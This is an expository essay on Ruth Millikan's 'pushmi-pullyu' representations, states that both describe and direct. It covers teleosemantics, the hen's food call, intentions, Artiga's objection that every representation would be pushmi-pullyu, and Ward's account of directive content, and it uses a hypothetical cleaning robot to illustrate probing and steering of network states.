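# Pushmi-pullyu representations: states that describe and direct at once

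## Background on describing and directing

A pushmi-pullyu representation is a single state or signal that at once describes how things are and directs what to do about it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced the term in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), taking the name from an animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. She proposed that many simple animal signals, such as a hen's food call, are of this type, and that beliefs and desires are later specialisations. Her proposal also raises the question of whether states in artificial networks describe and direct at once.

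Millikan illustrates the distinction between describing and directing with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, author of *Intention* (1957). A sheet of paper that reads "butter, eggs, bread" might be a shopping list, which directs the shopper, or an inventory, which describes what is already in the bag. If the bag holds margarine instead of butter, the mistake is the shopper's in the first case and the list's in the second. The words and the mismatch are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the groceries or the list should be corrected.

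Philosophers distinguish descriptive from directive states by their direction of fit. A descriptive state, such as a belief, an inventory or a statement of fact, should match how things are, and it is false if it does not. With a directive state, such as a desire, a shopping list or an order, things should come to match the state, and it is unsatisfied if they do not. When a descriptive state and the world don't match, the state is at fault, whereas with a directive state the fault lies with the world or with whoever was meant to change it.

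In Anscombe's own version, a detective's record takes the place of the inventory. The detective follows a man who is going round a town with a shopping list, and writes down what he buys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* reprints the passage, in which the man's wife complains that he has bought margarine when the list has butter on it. Anscombe remarks that he would hardly put things right by altering the list. She was writing about two ways in which a person can know what happens, by recording it correctly or by doing it on purpose. Later writers, beginning with John Searle in 1975, attributed to her the thesis that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. That thesis is the one that matters here, but her example also shows something that applies to it, which is that the role of the paper decides where the mistake lies, and inspecting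 the marks would not reveal this.

People decide whether a piece of writing describes or directs, but nobody decides this for a state in a brain, so it is hard to say what "fault" means when the state and the world don't match. Suppose someone believes that it will rain tomorrow and also hopes that it will. If the day stays dry, the belief and the hope both fail to match the world in exactly the same way, and the world did nothing wrong in either case. Saying that the brain's owner interprets one state as a forecast and the other as a wish does not help, because, as David Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*, interpretation in this sense is itself a mental state whose meaning would need explaining.

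### Content from function

Teleosemantics is a family of theories meant to explain a state's content, or what it represents, through biological function. A descriptive state's content is the condition under which it is true, and a directive state's content is the condition that would satisfy it.

Function here means what Millikan calls proper function, the effect that explains why a type of thing has been reproduced or kept. The function of kidneys is to filter waste from the blood, because this effect explains why there are still kidneys. A thing can therefore have a function it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland that no longer secretes melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and counts as damaged because it fails to do so. A thing can also have a function it seldom performs. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex, which may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps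 something out of the eye.

The words "or kept" are there because natural selection may not be the only process that confers functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists several proposals on which learning also confers them, including one by Justin Garson that requires only that a process retain some things and drop others, even if it copies nothing. This will matter for artificial networks, which have a training history but no offspring. Some philosophers instead define a part's function as what it contributes to the larger system, regardless of its history. Defenders of the historical view reply that this does not adequately account for malfunction, which the theory of content needs to explain error.

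A beaver that detects danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers nearby dive. On Millikan's theory, every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that uses it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. Here the producer is the mechanism that makes the first beaver slap the water, and the consumer is a mechanism in each of the others that makes it dive when it hears the splash. The producer and consumer can also be parts of the same animal. A frog's visual system produces an internal signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the frog's tongue is the signal's consumer.

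Papineau gives a general recipe for finding a representation's content. If a consumer responds to a representation R with some behaviour B, and B serves an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. In the beaver's case, R is the splash, B is the dive and E is escape. Diving leads to escape when there is danger about, so the splash represents danger at the place and time of the splash. When there is no danger, a dive only wastes energy, and such dives do not help explain why beavers still respond to splashes.

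Papineau's recipe also makes misrepresentation possible, because the causes of R do not appear in it. If a falling branch startles a beaver into slapping the water, the splash still represents danger, and it is false because there is no danger. Simpler theories have difficulty accounting for such errors. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it, and that Joan sees a small fox in the dusk and comes to believe that there is a cat in the garden. If small foxes sometimes cause this state, then it represents "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. On this theory, whatever causes an apparent error becomes part of what the state represents.

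The same holds, more surprisingly, when most alarms are false. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Papineau asks the reader to suppose that clouds and aircraft set off the great majority of eagle calls. Selection could well favour calling this readily, since a needless glance at the sky does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up has only ever helped when there was an eagle.

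The recipe needs some restriction, since past dives also depended on gravity, and nobody wants to say that a splash represents gravity. Marc Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* bases its version of the theory on the least detailed explanation of how the consumer has done its job. Danger has to appear in that explanation, while gravity appears only in a much more detailed one. Philosophers dispute whether such restrictions leave exactly one content. For the frog's signal, they have proposed "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing", among others.

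Functions also give direction of fit a literal meaning. For Millikan, a state is directive when its proper function is to guide its consumer to produce the condition that would satisfy it, as a blueprint guides a builder. A state is descriptive when its truth condition must hold for the consumer, using the state as designed, to succeed at its own job. So a belief that it will rain tomorrow must be true if plans that rest on it are to succeed, while a hope for rain carries no such requirement. Millikan grants that the hope is an awkward case, since no normal human action will make it rain. She answers that the systems that form and act on desires survived because desires sometimes did lead to their own fulfilment, and that a function can go unperformed most of the time.

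The directive test concerns what a state is supposed to bring about, and the descriptive test concerns what must be true for its use to succeed. As worded, the tests allow one state to pass both.

### Beliefs, desires and practical inference

The usual picture of human action assigns describing and directing to separate states. For example, a woman about to go out in the rain wants to stay dry and believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, so she goes to the closet. This is practical inference, which combines a state about facts with a state about goals to reach an action. She needs both states, because the belief would not move someone who had no use for an umbrella, and the wish to stay dry would not alone favour the closet over the kitchen.

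Because the two states are separate, each can combine with other states. She could use the belief about the umbrella if she wanted to lend it to a neighbour, and Millikan notes that she could also use it to infer whether Susan had returned the umbrella, without any wish to stay dry. The wish, combined with a belief that a taxi is waiting outside, would lead her to the kerb. She can also revise one state without changing the other. If she learns that her brother has taken the umbrella, she gives up the belief but still wishes to stay dry. An agent that keeps descriptive and directive states separate in this way, and combines them to act, has a split system. In a split system, there is a fact about whether a given state is a goal or a belief, even if an outsider may find it hard to discover.

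The functional account carries over to such agents with one refinement. The consumer of a belief is now the machinery of decision, whose job is to get the agent what she desires, so the belief about the closet is true just when acting on it would, in the intended way, satisfy the desires it serves. Papineau treats desires as having narrow functions of their own. The desire for water has done its job once it gets water into the body, even if a diseased stomach then makes the water useless. He also answers the worry that false beliefs sometimes succeed. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. Its thirst has achieved its end, but its belief has not done its own job, which was to match the monkey's movements to water in the stream.

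Some animals seem to lack separate belief-like and desire-like states. Papineau cites physiological evidence that frogs have no integrated decision-making in which belief-like states serve desires. One channel of visual information guides their snapping at prey, another guides them round obstacles, and a third controls their jumps away from looming threats. Damage to the frog's visual system can disrupt one of these abilities while sparing another, and the information in each channel is unavailable to the others. So when a fly crosses the frog's view, the signal goes to the tongue, and the frog appears to have no standing desire for food that a neutral report about the fly could combine with.

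### Terms from machine learning

A trained network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure has set by making repeated small changes that improve some score. The numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output are its internal activity, and a "state" of a network usually means a pattern in that activity.

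An imaginary cleaning robot can illustrate the remaining terms. Its network takes in camera images and outputs commands to the wheels. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, such as turning left when the charging dock is on the left. Reward is a number the robot receives based on how well it does, such as one point for reaching the dock. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to increase total reward. Reward shapes the network from outside, so the trained network need not contain any state that represents reward. Some methods learn action values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts the state of its environment and how that state changes, such as where the dock will appear in the camera image after a left turn.

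Researchers have two main ways of finding out what a pattern of activity in a network does. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some quantity off the network's internal activity. They record the activity at many moments, note which side the dock was on each time, train the classifier on these recordings, and check whether it can tell the side from new ones. The other is steering, which means changing the internal activity directly and watching how behaviour changes. For example, they might add the pattern that usually occurs when the dock is on the left and see whether the robot turns left.

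In the beaver example's terms, a probe gives evidence about the producer's side, namely what a state varies with, and steering gives evidence about the consumer's side. A successful probe does not show that the rest of the network uses the quantity. Successful steering shows that the state affects behaviour but not how, since changing an agent's belief about where the dock is would change its path, and so would changing its wish to go there.

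### One state with two jobs

Suppose researchers find a pattern in the robot that varies with which side the dock is on, turns the wheels towards that side, and feeds into nothing else. Turning earns reward only if the dock is on that side, so the pattern passes Millikan's test for a descriptive state. Training kept the pattern because of the turns it produced, so it also seems to pass her test for a directive state. The same applies to the beaver's splash if hearing it leads directly to a dive. The dive is useful only if danger is near, and the splash's purpose is to produce the dive.

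Can a single state both describe and direct, or is each of these a description paired with a separate instruction? If one state can do both, does it still make sense to ask whether it is a goal or a belief? Someone could make the robot seek out a different spot while keeping its knowledge of where the dock is only if the goal and the knowledge were separable. If the robot has only this one pattern, it is hard to say what, if anything, would make "goal" a better name for it than "belief about the dock".

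## Millikan's case for states that do both

Millikan argues that a single state can both describe and direct. Her argument begins with the claim that what a state represents depends on how its consumer uses it. She therefore rejects the view that a representation is a neutral content, such as "food over there", plus an attitude towards it, such as believing that there is food over there or wanting there to be. On that view, a state that both described and directed would have two attitudes to one content. On Millikan's view, a state that passes both the directive and the descriptive test has a content under each, and the two contents can differ.

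### The hen's food call

When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks run to her and eat. Chicks still respond to the call because responding has fed them, so a function of the call is to bring them to the food. This makes the call directive, with a content like "come here now and eat". But running to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food where she is, so the call is also descriptive, with a content like "here's food now".

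The descriptive and directive contents of a hen's food call can fail separately. If the hen has found food and her chicks ignore the call, the description is true but the directive is not satisfied, and the fault lies with the chicks. If she calls over a pebble, the description is false, and the fault lies with the call, since the chicks that run to her have responded as they should.

Millikan makes two assumptions about chickens, which she calls reasonable but does not support with evidence. One is that selection has kept the call only because it brings chicks to food. If chicks also used the call to learn which corners of the yard usually have food, the call would still be true only if there was food. But running to the hen would be just one of its uses, and it would be less clear that the call was an instruction to run.

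She also assumes that the call connects directly with action. A chick with a more human mind might hear the call, come to believe that there is food over there, draw on its desire to eat, and conclude that it should go. For that chick, the call would only need to describe where the food is. The example therefore shows how a pushmi-pullyu state is possible, and that real hens produce one only if both assumptions are true.

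Because the connection is direct, a difference in where the food is leads to a difference in where the chick goes, without the chick weighing up what to do. The dance a honeybee uses to direct others to nectar has the same feature in a more elaborate form. Shea (2008), reviewing Millikan's 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a vertical dance with three waggles, which might send the other bees 150 metres towards the sun before they search. The number of waggles both corresponds to how far away the nectar is and sets how far the bees fly.

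### Why the call is not a conjunction

If Millikan's assumptions are right, a chick can't use the information in the call for anything except coming to eat. The call therefore differs from a description and an instruction joined together, as in a note that reads "There is food by the barn. Come and eat." A reader who isn't hungry could ignore the note's second sentence and use the first to tell a neighbour about the food.

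The call looks like the note partly because stating its contents in English takes two clauses. Millikan (2008), in *Some Different Ways to Think*, makes a related point about bee dances. To state in English when a dance is true, we have to mention the hive, the sun and the nectar, but no part of the dance stands for any of these. We can change an English sentence's subject or negate it, but no variation of the dance would give the position of something other than nectar or indicate where there is no nectar. By the same reasoning, needing two clauses to translate a hen's call is not evidence that the call has two parts.

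Millikan's main argument is that an animal can use purely descriptive and purely directive states only if it is capable of at least simple practical inference, because it has to combine facts with goals in order to act. A pushmi-pullyu state can help an animal that has no such ability. Millikan concludes that pushmi-pullyu states are more primitive than the two pure kinds, and are not conjunctions of them. She adds that storing information that has no immediate use, or representing goals that one doesn't yet know how to act on, is surely more advanced.

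This is a good argument against the idea that a chick joins a belief to a desire. It may not rule out a simpler arrangement, in which the call produces a state that means "food there" and a fixed link leads from this state to another that means "go there". This arrangement needs no inference, but it seems to involve two states.

Millikan doesn't discuss this arrangement in the chick, but her remarks on bees suggest a reply. She mentions evidence that a bee following a dance first marks the nectar's position on an inner map. If the bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect the nectar, she argues, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu state, and so is the dance that produces it. The same would be true of the chick's "food there" state. If it does nothing except set off the running, it passes the directive test and was never a pure description. On this reply, it matters whether any stage between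 the chick's ear and its legs has another use, but not how many stages there are. Artiga objects that Millikan's theory, applied consistently, would make every representation a pushmi-pullyu state, including beliefs.

### Intentions

Millikan thinks human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu states too, although they work differently from the hen's call. Suppose a man intends to take the eight o'clock train tomorrow. The intention leads him to set an alarm and go to the station. He also uses it to plan around his own future, turning down an invitation to breakfast at half past eight because he will be on the train.

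Many philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that they will do it. If the only basic states are beliefs and desires, whether an intention includes a belief looks like a question about the meaning of the word "intention". Millikan suggests that the link may instead be a fact about brains. The brain already uses a representation of what a person is going to do to guide their action. To plan the rest of their day, the person needs a representation of the same future. A second copy would waste space and require extra mechanisms, so it would be better to use the first one for both purposes.

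With intentions, the descriptive and directive contents are the same. The hen's call describes food and directs movement, but "I take the eight o'clock train" is both what the man is supposed to bring about and what he expects. With the call, a change in the world changes what the chick does, whereas a change in the man's goal changes what he expects to happen. If he decides on the ten o'clock train instead, he expects to be at home at half past eight and can accept the invitation.

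Millikan offers this as a hypothesis, and the support for it is weaker than in the hen's case. One copy would be more economical than two, which is a reason to expect one, but brains may not be economical in this respect. Her argument that pushmi-pullyu states are more primitive doesn't support the hypothesis, since people who form intentions already have beliefs, desires and practical inference. The hypothesis depends on whether the brain uses one representation or two.

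The link between intending and believing is also open to doubt, since a smoker might sincerely intend to quit while doubting that she will. In *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan writes of "confident intentions". According to Raiskums's (2005) summary of the book, she holds that their descriptive and directive sides are in the same code, so that the same aspect of the representation produces the action and represents the future. The smoker's intention is not confident, so it would not be a counterexample to this narrower claim.

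### Perception, norms and language

Millikan applies the idea to several other human and animal cases, more tentatively as she goes on. The psychologist James J. Gibson held that animals perceive affordances, or opportunities for action, such as a path to walk along or an object to grasp. On Millikan's account, a percept of one's surroundings describes their layout and also represents possible ways of moving through them. She counts this second aspect as directive because there would be no reason to represent what an animal can do unless the animal sometimes did it. This is a looser sense of "directive" than the one that applies to the hen's call. A staircase affords both climbing and sitting, and seeing it does not seem to direct anyone to do one rather than the other.

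Millikan says that her account of imitation is speculative. She cites cells in the premotor cortex of monkeys that fire both when a monkey is about to grasp a small piece of food with its fingers and when it sees another monkey do this. She also cites an infant who copied facial expressions forty minutes after birth. She suggests that infants may have states that picture what someone else is doing and at the same time direct them to do it.

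Social norms may work in a similar way. A child who hears "We don't eat peas with our fingers" learns what people do and what to do, apparently as a single lesson. Millikan proposes that people grasp many norms and roles this way, including what teachers do and how the chair of a meeting behaves. If everyone has such states, people follow the norms and expect others to follow them, which keeps their behaviour coordinated. She seriously proposes this as a possible neural mechanism, though she has no direct evidence for it. She also accepts that people can think about norms in a more sophisticated way that separates description from prescription.

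If people have such states, languages might include sentences whose function is to produce them. Millikan thinks English uses ordinary declarative sentences for this. "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" is meant to give a soldier an intention directly, without first giving him a desire to reason from.

Millikan makes a more detailed argument about performatives, which are sentences that a speaker can use to do the very thing they mention. Suppose the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", and everyone ignores her and debates three more motions. In one sense the sentence was true, because the chair had the authority to end the meeting and did so, but in another sense it seems to have been false. On Millikan's account, the sentence has two descriptive functions and a directive one. It describes the chair's move, and this description is true if the right person makes the move at the right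 time. It also directs people to finish, and leads them to expect that the proceedings will end. When the debate continues, the directive goes unsatisfied and the expectation is false, even though the meeting ended when the chair spoke.

The linguistic cases depend on the further claim that sentence patterns have proper functions of their own because speakers keep copying them. Shea doubts this, since it isn't clear that words or sentences are under stable enough selection to have functions apart from the purposes of the people who use them. If he is right, the chair's words may get their double role from her own purposes. The objection wouldn't affect the animal cases, because natural selection gives the hen's call its function.

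Millikan is most cautious about words for "thick concepts", such as "rude" and "graceful". These words seem to describe something and also prescribe an attitude towards it. She isn't sure what an attitude in this everyday sense is, or whether the notion of a directive can capture it, so she claims only that such words are at least close relatives of pushmi-pullyu representations.

### How a state stops being pushmi-pullyu

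For the first few days of its life, a rat pup that feels a nipple against its face turns and sucks, whether or not it is hungry. In *Some Different Ways to Think*, Millikan treats the neural signal behind this as a pushmi-pullyu state that indicates a nipple and directs the pup to suck. A few days later, the pup sucks only when it is hungry. If a well-fed pup touches a nipple, the signal may still occur, but it does not reach the nerves that control sucking. Millikan says the signal is then only potentially a pushmi-pullyu state, because it registers the nipple without yet directing anything. She now understands the perception of an affordance in this way, whereas in 1995 she counted it as directive without this qualification.

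The well-fed pup's signal is not a pure description either. Its only function is to help the pup suck when it is hungry, so the pup perceives the nipple as something to suck. The hunger signal also describes and directs, since it indicates that the body is short of food and has the function of correcting this. But it can't get the pup fed unless the pup also finds a nipple. So even in an animal that doesn't yet have beliefs or desires, a state that sets a goal can work with a state that shows how to reach it. Millikan thinks there may also be pure goal signals, such as drives that arise in a regular cycle without indicating any particular fact.

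In *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan conjectures that all the signals nonhuman animals send one another are pushmi-pullyu, according to Trakakis's review. He also quotes her as saying that an animal with only such states is at a disadvantage because it does not represent its goals in a way that lets it know when it has reached them. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of course notes, connects this with animals that keep repeating a behaviour even when it achieves nothing, such as the *Sphex* wasp.

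Raiskums reports that a state becomes a pure representation of fact when it represents an object apart from the object's momentary relation to the acting animal. Such a state is not tied to one purpose, and the animal can combine it with others to produce new actions. For example, a squirrel might represent a branch only as something to jump to now, or it might represent where the branch is in the tree, which it could use to feed, hide or get to the next tree. A state becomes purely directive when it represents the outcome the animal is trying to reach and the animal uses it to adjust what it is doing. Millikan hypothesizes that some animals evolved a common system for representing present states, future states and goals.

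People go further and collect facts they never expect to use, such as what Napoleon did after Elba. Millikan (2014), in *What's inside a thinking animal?*, asks how this is possible, given that an animal needs some way to check that it is identifying things correctly. A dog can learn to tell cats from rabbits by dealing with them, since cats scratch and rabbits dive into the brush, but this check works only for things that matter to what the dog does. She speculates that people can also check one judgment against another. Someone who judges that a table top is square can look at it from another angle, feel it and measure its diagonals. If the results conflict, she knows something is wrong before she acts on any of them. This requires representations that have a subject and a predicate and can be negated, because otherwise they could not contradict one another.

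In this paper Millikan ties the new kind of representation to the development of language. In her blog post *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, she suggests that human thought may have represented pure facts before language did, and that all animal knowledge might be knowledge of how to do things.

This last suggestion is hard to reconcile with Raiskums's report that, in the 2004 book, some animals have representations of fact that are not tied to any purpose. One way to resolve the conflict is to distinguish states with many possible uses from states with none. The squirrel's knowledge of the tree could serve many purposes without including any useless facts. The 1995 argument seems to need only states with many possible uses, since Millikan's example of a pure description there is a belief about an umbrella, which is useful in several ways.

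## Two contents, one content or no settled content

On Millikan's account, beliefs and desires developed out of pushmi-pullyu states, so it must be possible for a state to describe without directing, or to direct without describing. Artiga argues that Millikan's theory of content rules this out. If he is right, every representation has both contents, so the term "pushmi-pullyu" doesn't distinguish the hen's call from the belief about the umbrella.

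### Artiga's argument

Artiga adds to the functional account of representation the principle that if a state has the function of making its consumer produce an effect, it directs the consumer to produce that effect. He thinks the pushmi-pullyu idea depends on this principle.

1. A state is a representation if, and only if, it stands between a producer and a consumer whose functions fit together. The producer's function is to help the consumer by making the state when a certain condition holds. The consumer's function is to bring about certain effects.
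2. For any such state, (a) the explanation of how the consumer has brought about its effects must mention some condition, and (b) the state has the function of making the consumer bring those effects about.
3. Given 2(a), the state describes that condition.
4. Given 2(b), the state directs the consumer to bring about those effects.
5. So every representation both describes and directs.

Artiga means the conclusion to cover every possible representation. Teleosemantics is supposed to explain what makes something a representation, much as chemistry explains what makes something water, so whatever follows from its definitions holds without exception. It is much harder to accept that no representation could have just one content than that all the representations in nature happen to have two.

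The conclusion also removes what Artiga sees as the main reason for thinking that simple signals direct. Orders and desires clearly direct, and a theory of content has to explain how anything came to do so. The pushmi-pullyu idea seems to explain this by holding that the two contents began together and later separated. But if every representation must have both, they can never separate. Artiga adds that his argument would explain why Millikan finds pushmi-pullyu states in so many places, from animal signals to performatives and the word "rude".

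His rival view, which he calls the Simple Account, is that simple states only describe. Red-backed salamanders, for example, forage less when the water around them smells of a predator such as a garter snake. The salamander's internal state represents a predator nearby, because foraging less has helped only when there was a predator. This explanation doesn't require the state to be an order to stop foraging as well, since foraging less is just what the consumer does when it receives the state.

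On the Simple Account, the hen's call means that there is food where she is, and running is the chicks' response to it. If the chicks ignore a true call, a mechanism in them has failed to do its job, but the call has no directive content to go unsatisfied. The two accounts therefore agree about which calls and which chicks are at fault, and disagree only about whether the chicks have also failed to carry out an instruction.

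Artiga doesn't claim to have shown that the Simple Account is true. The Simple Account doesn't explain where desires come from, but he argues that the pushmi-pullyu account has no advantage over it in this respect. He also leaves open whether the pushmi-pullyu idea or the functional theory of content should be given up.

### Whether only some effects count

The obvious way to resist the argument is to restrict premise 4, so that a state directs only if it is coupled to a particular response. Artiga quotes passages in which Papineau and Millikan both seem to have this restriction in mind. Papineau writes that a state loses its directive content when it is no longer devoted to any specific behaviour. Under this restriction, the hen's call directs, while the belief about the umbrella only describes.

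Coupling in this sense doesn't require a single fixed response. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. The rat's state can lead it to press or not, but still counts as coupled because, when the rat is hungry, it presses automatically in response to the light. This reply comes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between coupled and decoupled states.

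Artiga answers that, even if the restriction works, it allows decoupled states to be purely descriptive but allows no state to be purely directive. Any coupled state that directs its consumer to do something will also describe, since doing anything successfully depends on some condition that the explanation must mention. Orders and desires therefore remain as unexplained as they were on the Simple Account.

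He also argues that the restriction doesn't work, because decoupled states have functions of producing effects too. Suppose that beavers have no fixed response to a tail splash. Some hide, some run away, some attack the predator, some guard the burrow, and some stop and think about what to do. Suppose too that all these responses help explain why beavers still attend to splashes. The splash would still mean danger, because danger is the condition that made each response useful. But we can only say this if we know which responses to include, since a beaver may do many things after a splash that have nothing to do with why the signal survived. Artiga concludes that the splash has the function of producing a definite, though perhaps very broad, set of responses. By premise 4, the splash directs beavers to produce them.

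This seems to prove less than Artiga needs. He is right that the theory has to pick out the behaviours that explain why a state was kept, but it doesn't follow that the state has the function of producing them. Each time the belief about the umbrella has been useful, a desire or a question determined how it was used, and without one the belief would have led to nothing.

Artiga could say that the belief directs its owner to do whichever of these things suits her purposes, and he allows that a decoupled state's directive content may be much less definite than a coupled one's. But it is hard to see how anyone could disobey such an instruction except by reasoning badly. Chicks that ignore their mother's call have failed to do something specific, whereas the woman who leaves the umbrella in the closet because the sun is out hasn't failed to do anything her belief directed.

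A defender could look for another feature that separates simple representations from the rest, such as leading to an action rather than a decision. Artiga requires that any such feature exist independently of observers and explain why the two groups differ in content. Simple states tend to represent concrete things and complex states can represent abstract ones, but that is no reason to think that only simple states direct. Millikan also counts some sophisticated items as pushmi-pullyu, such as the sentence about eating peas with our fingers, so the feature would have to separate that sentence from sentences that only describe.

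Decoupling still looks like the best candidate despite Artiga's objections, because a state hasn't directed an animal to achieve something if other states determine what the animal will try to achieve.

### Whether the argument fits Millikan's definitions

Millikan replied that Artiga's conclusions rest on misunderstandings of her position, and that he omits central features of it that are incompatible with his argument. Her definitions, which Artiga quotes, differ from his premises in ways that partly support her reply.

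Premise 4 is looser than Millikan's test for a directive state. Artiga requires only that the state have the function of making its consumer produce some effect, while Millikan requires that the effect be the one that would satisfy the state, as a finished building satisfies a blueprint. The belief about the umbrella affects what the woman does, but nothing she does would satisfy it in the way that staying dry would satisfy her desire. On Millikan's wording, then, premise 4 doesn't apply to beliefs, and the argument doesn't show that they are directive.

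Premise 1 is also questionable, because it makes description part of the definition of a representation. It requires the producer to have the function of making the state when a certain condition holds, so a state that only directed would not be a representation. It is then unsurprising that Artiga finds no purely directive representations. Millikan's test for a directive state doesn't mention such a condition. One of her possible examples of a pure goal signal is a drive that arises in a regular cycle, regardless of the state of the animal or its surroundings. Such a drive could have the function of getting an animal to eat without having the function of indicating anything.

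Artiga replies that an animal looking for food succeeds only if there is food to find. Millikan's test for a descriptive state concerns what must hold for the consumer to succeed, so by that test the drive seems to represent food as available. The same reasoning would make a person's thirst false in a desert, which is odd. To avoid this, the test needs a further requirement, such as that the producer has the function of making the state vary with the condition. Thirst increases as the body dries out, whether or not there is water nearby, so it would not describe the water.

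But thirst would then describe the dryness of the body. Millikan treats hunger in much the same way, as both describing and directing. So her theory can allow for pure goal signals, but signals of such bodily needs are not among them, and many of the states people ordinarily call desires may describe something too.

Her definitions therefore seem to block the argument that every representation must be pushmi-pullyu. Artiga also complains that Millikan and her followers give many examples of pure descriptions and pure directives but don't identify the mechanism that separates the two contents, and the definitions don't address this. Her account of the rat pup at most begins to identify such a mechanism, since even the well-fed pup's signal has no use apart from feeding.

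### Using half of a content

Even if Artiga's argument were sound, it might be a reason to give up the functional theory of content rather than pushmi-pullyu states. Millikan's reason for believing in such states, that an animal can act on them without making inferences, doesn't depend on any particular theory of content.

It also suggests a test that doesn't depend on functions. Millikan says that a pushmi-pullyu state is not a mere conjunction of a descriptive state and a directive state. In logic, anyone who has "A and B" can use A alone as a premise. So if an animal can isolate one half of a state's content and use it in a different inference, it has in effect produced a separate representation of that half, and the original state was a conjunction. A state is also not pushmi-pullyu if the animal can build it by adding a separate instruction to a separate description. The test still allows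 pushmi-pullyu states to play a part in some inferences, since an animal might use the whole state.

Suppose a well-fed chick hears the food call, stays where it is, and goes to the spot an hour later when it is hungry. The chick appears to have kept "food there" and dropped "come now", which would make its state a conjunction. But the call might instead have caused two states in the chick, one that would have made it run if it had been hungry and one that it stored. The test would then show that the chick has a purely descriptive state, but not that the other state was ever a conjunction. To apply the test properly, we would have to know which internal state the chick is reusing.

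Intentions are a harder case. A man who intends to take the eight o'clock train uses "I will be on the train" as a premise when he turns down a breakfast invitation. If he is using the descriptive content of his intention separately from its directive content, then intentions are not pushmi-pullyu states, contrary to Millikan's hypothesis. She could answer that an intention has only one content, because what he is to do is also what he expects to happen, and that he uses all of it when he plans his morning. Testing whether the descriptive content can be used separately seems to give a clear result only where the two contents differ, as they do in the hen's call.

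Someone who applies the test strictly may conclude that pushmi-pullyu states clearly help explain primitive organisms but do little or nothing to explain human thought and language, affordances, or signalling between complex animals. The same reasoning also casts doubt on whether the states of primitive organisms are representations. A belief is a representation partly because its owner can draw conclusions from it. If the chick can do nothing with "food there" except run, its state resembles a switch and is perhaps at best a borderline representation.

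Millikan doesn't entirely disagree. In a passage from *Varieties of Meaning* that Artiga quotes, she says that the simplest signals, including chemical messengers in the body, represent things in the way that zero is a number. Counting zero as a number is useful because it clarifies how zero relates to the other numbers, and she thinks counting simple signals as representations will likewise clarify how they relate to more sophisticated ones. If the comparison is right, whether the hen's call is a representation may be partly a decision about how to use the word, though it would still matter whether the chick can use half of the content.

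### What makes a state a command

Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026) is about the difference between a representation and a switch. The challenge comes from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asked what a state has to do in a system to function as a representation there. An answer must not be so broad that it applies to everything. The immune system responds reliably to infections, for example, but Ramsey thinks it would be a mistake to say it represents them.

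Ward points out that philosophers have mostly asked this question about descriptive states, and she asks it about directive ones. She uses "trigger" for a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. The heart's contractions reliably send oxygen round the body, but they don't command the blood to deliver it. Likewise, when a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires and a muscle contracts, the firing causes the contraction but doesn't instruct the muscle to contract. Causes and effects fully explain such cases, so describing them as commands adds nothing.

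On Ward's view, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex can produce a successful grasp through different movements, depending on the hand's position and the object's shape. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Saying what such a state represents helps to explain how the system reaches one result in varying conditions. The state only has to be able to work in several ways, so one that had always produced the same grasp would still qualify if it would have produced a different one after the loss of a finger.

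She adds that the state must make a specific contribution to the outcome, so that fine changes in the state lead to fine changes in what happens. For example, some activity in the cerebellum keeps the body balanced while a person throws a ball. Throwing depends on that activity, but the activity doesn't represent "throw the ball", because it contributes in the same general way to many other actions.

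Ward doesn't discuss the hen, but she counts the bee dance as a directive representation because the bees that follow it can reach the location however the wind requires them to fly. By the same reasoning, the hen's call directs if it brings chicks to the food by whatever route is open, including round a fence or over a log. If the call only sets off a fixed run, it is a trigger and has no directive content, though it might still describe. Ward allows for states that both describe and direct, so her view is compatible with Millikan's, but it sets a stricter condition for directive content.

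The requirement depends on what counts as a different behaviour. Running straight to the hen and running round a bucket might be two behaviours or one. Ward considers this problem for her own examples, since a heart beating at 80 beats per minute could be said to behave differently from one beating at 90. She suggests that the aims of the explanation might determine how finely to divide behaviours, or that two behaviours might count as different only if the consumer treats them as different. She acknowledges that, on the first suggestion, whether a state is a representation at all would depend on context, and that the second may be circular. A chick that slightly alters its stride would be a borderline case on either suggestion.

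Ward's view also seems to conflict with a common one, on which a state's content is more directive the more tightly the state is tied to behaviour. Those she lists as holding it include the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who defines a directive representation as one that tells its consumers what to do. Ward replies that philosophers in this tradition, including those who work on signalling games, assume that the signal is a representation and ask only how directive its content is. A tight connection is not enough to make something a representation, since otherwise the heart would be commanding the blood.

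Much of the conflict disappears if we separate the outcome from the movements that lead to it. The hen's call is tied to one outcome, the chicks coming to eat, but perhaps not to one set of movements. The belief about the umbrella is not tied to any outcome, since different desires put it to different uses. So the call can be coupled in Papineau and Millikan's sense and decouplable in Ward's. Ward herself suggests something similar, that some of the philosophers she disagrees with may mean that a directive state is tied to a distant result that different behaviours can bring about.

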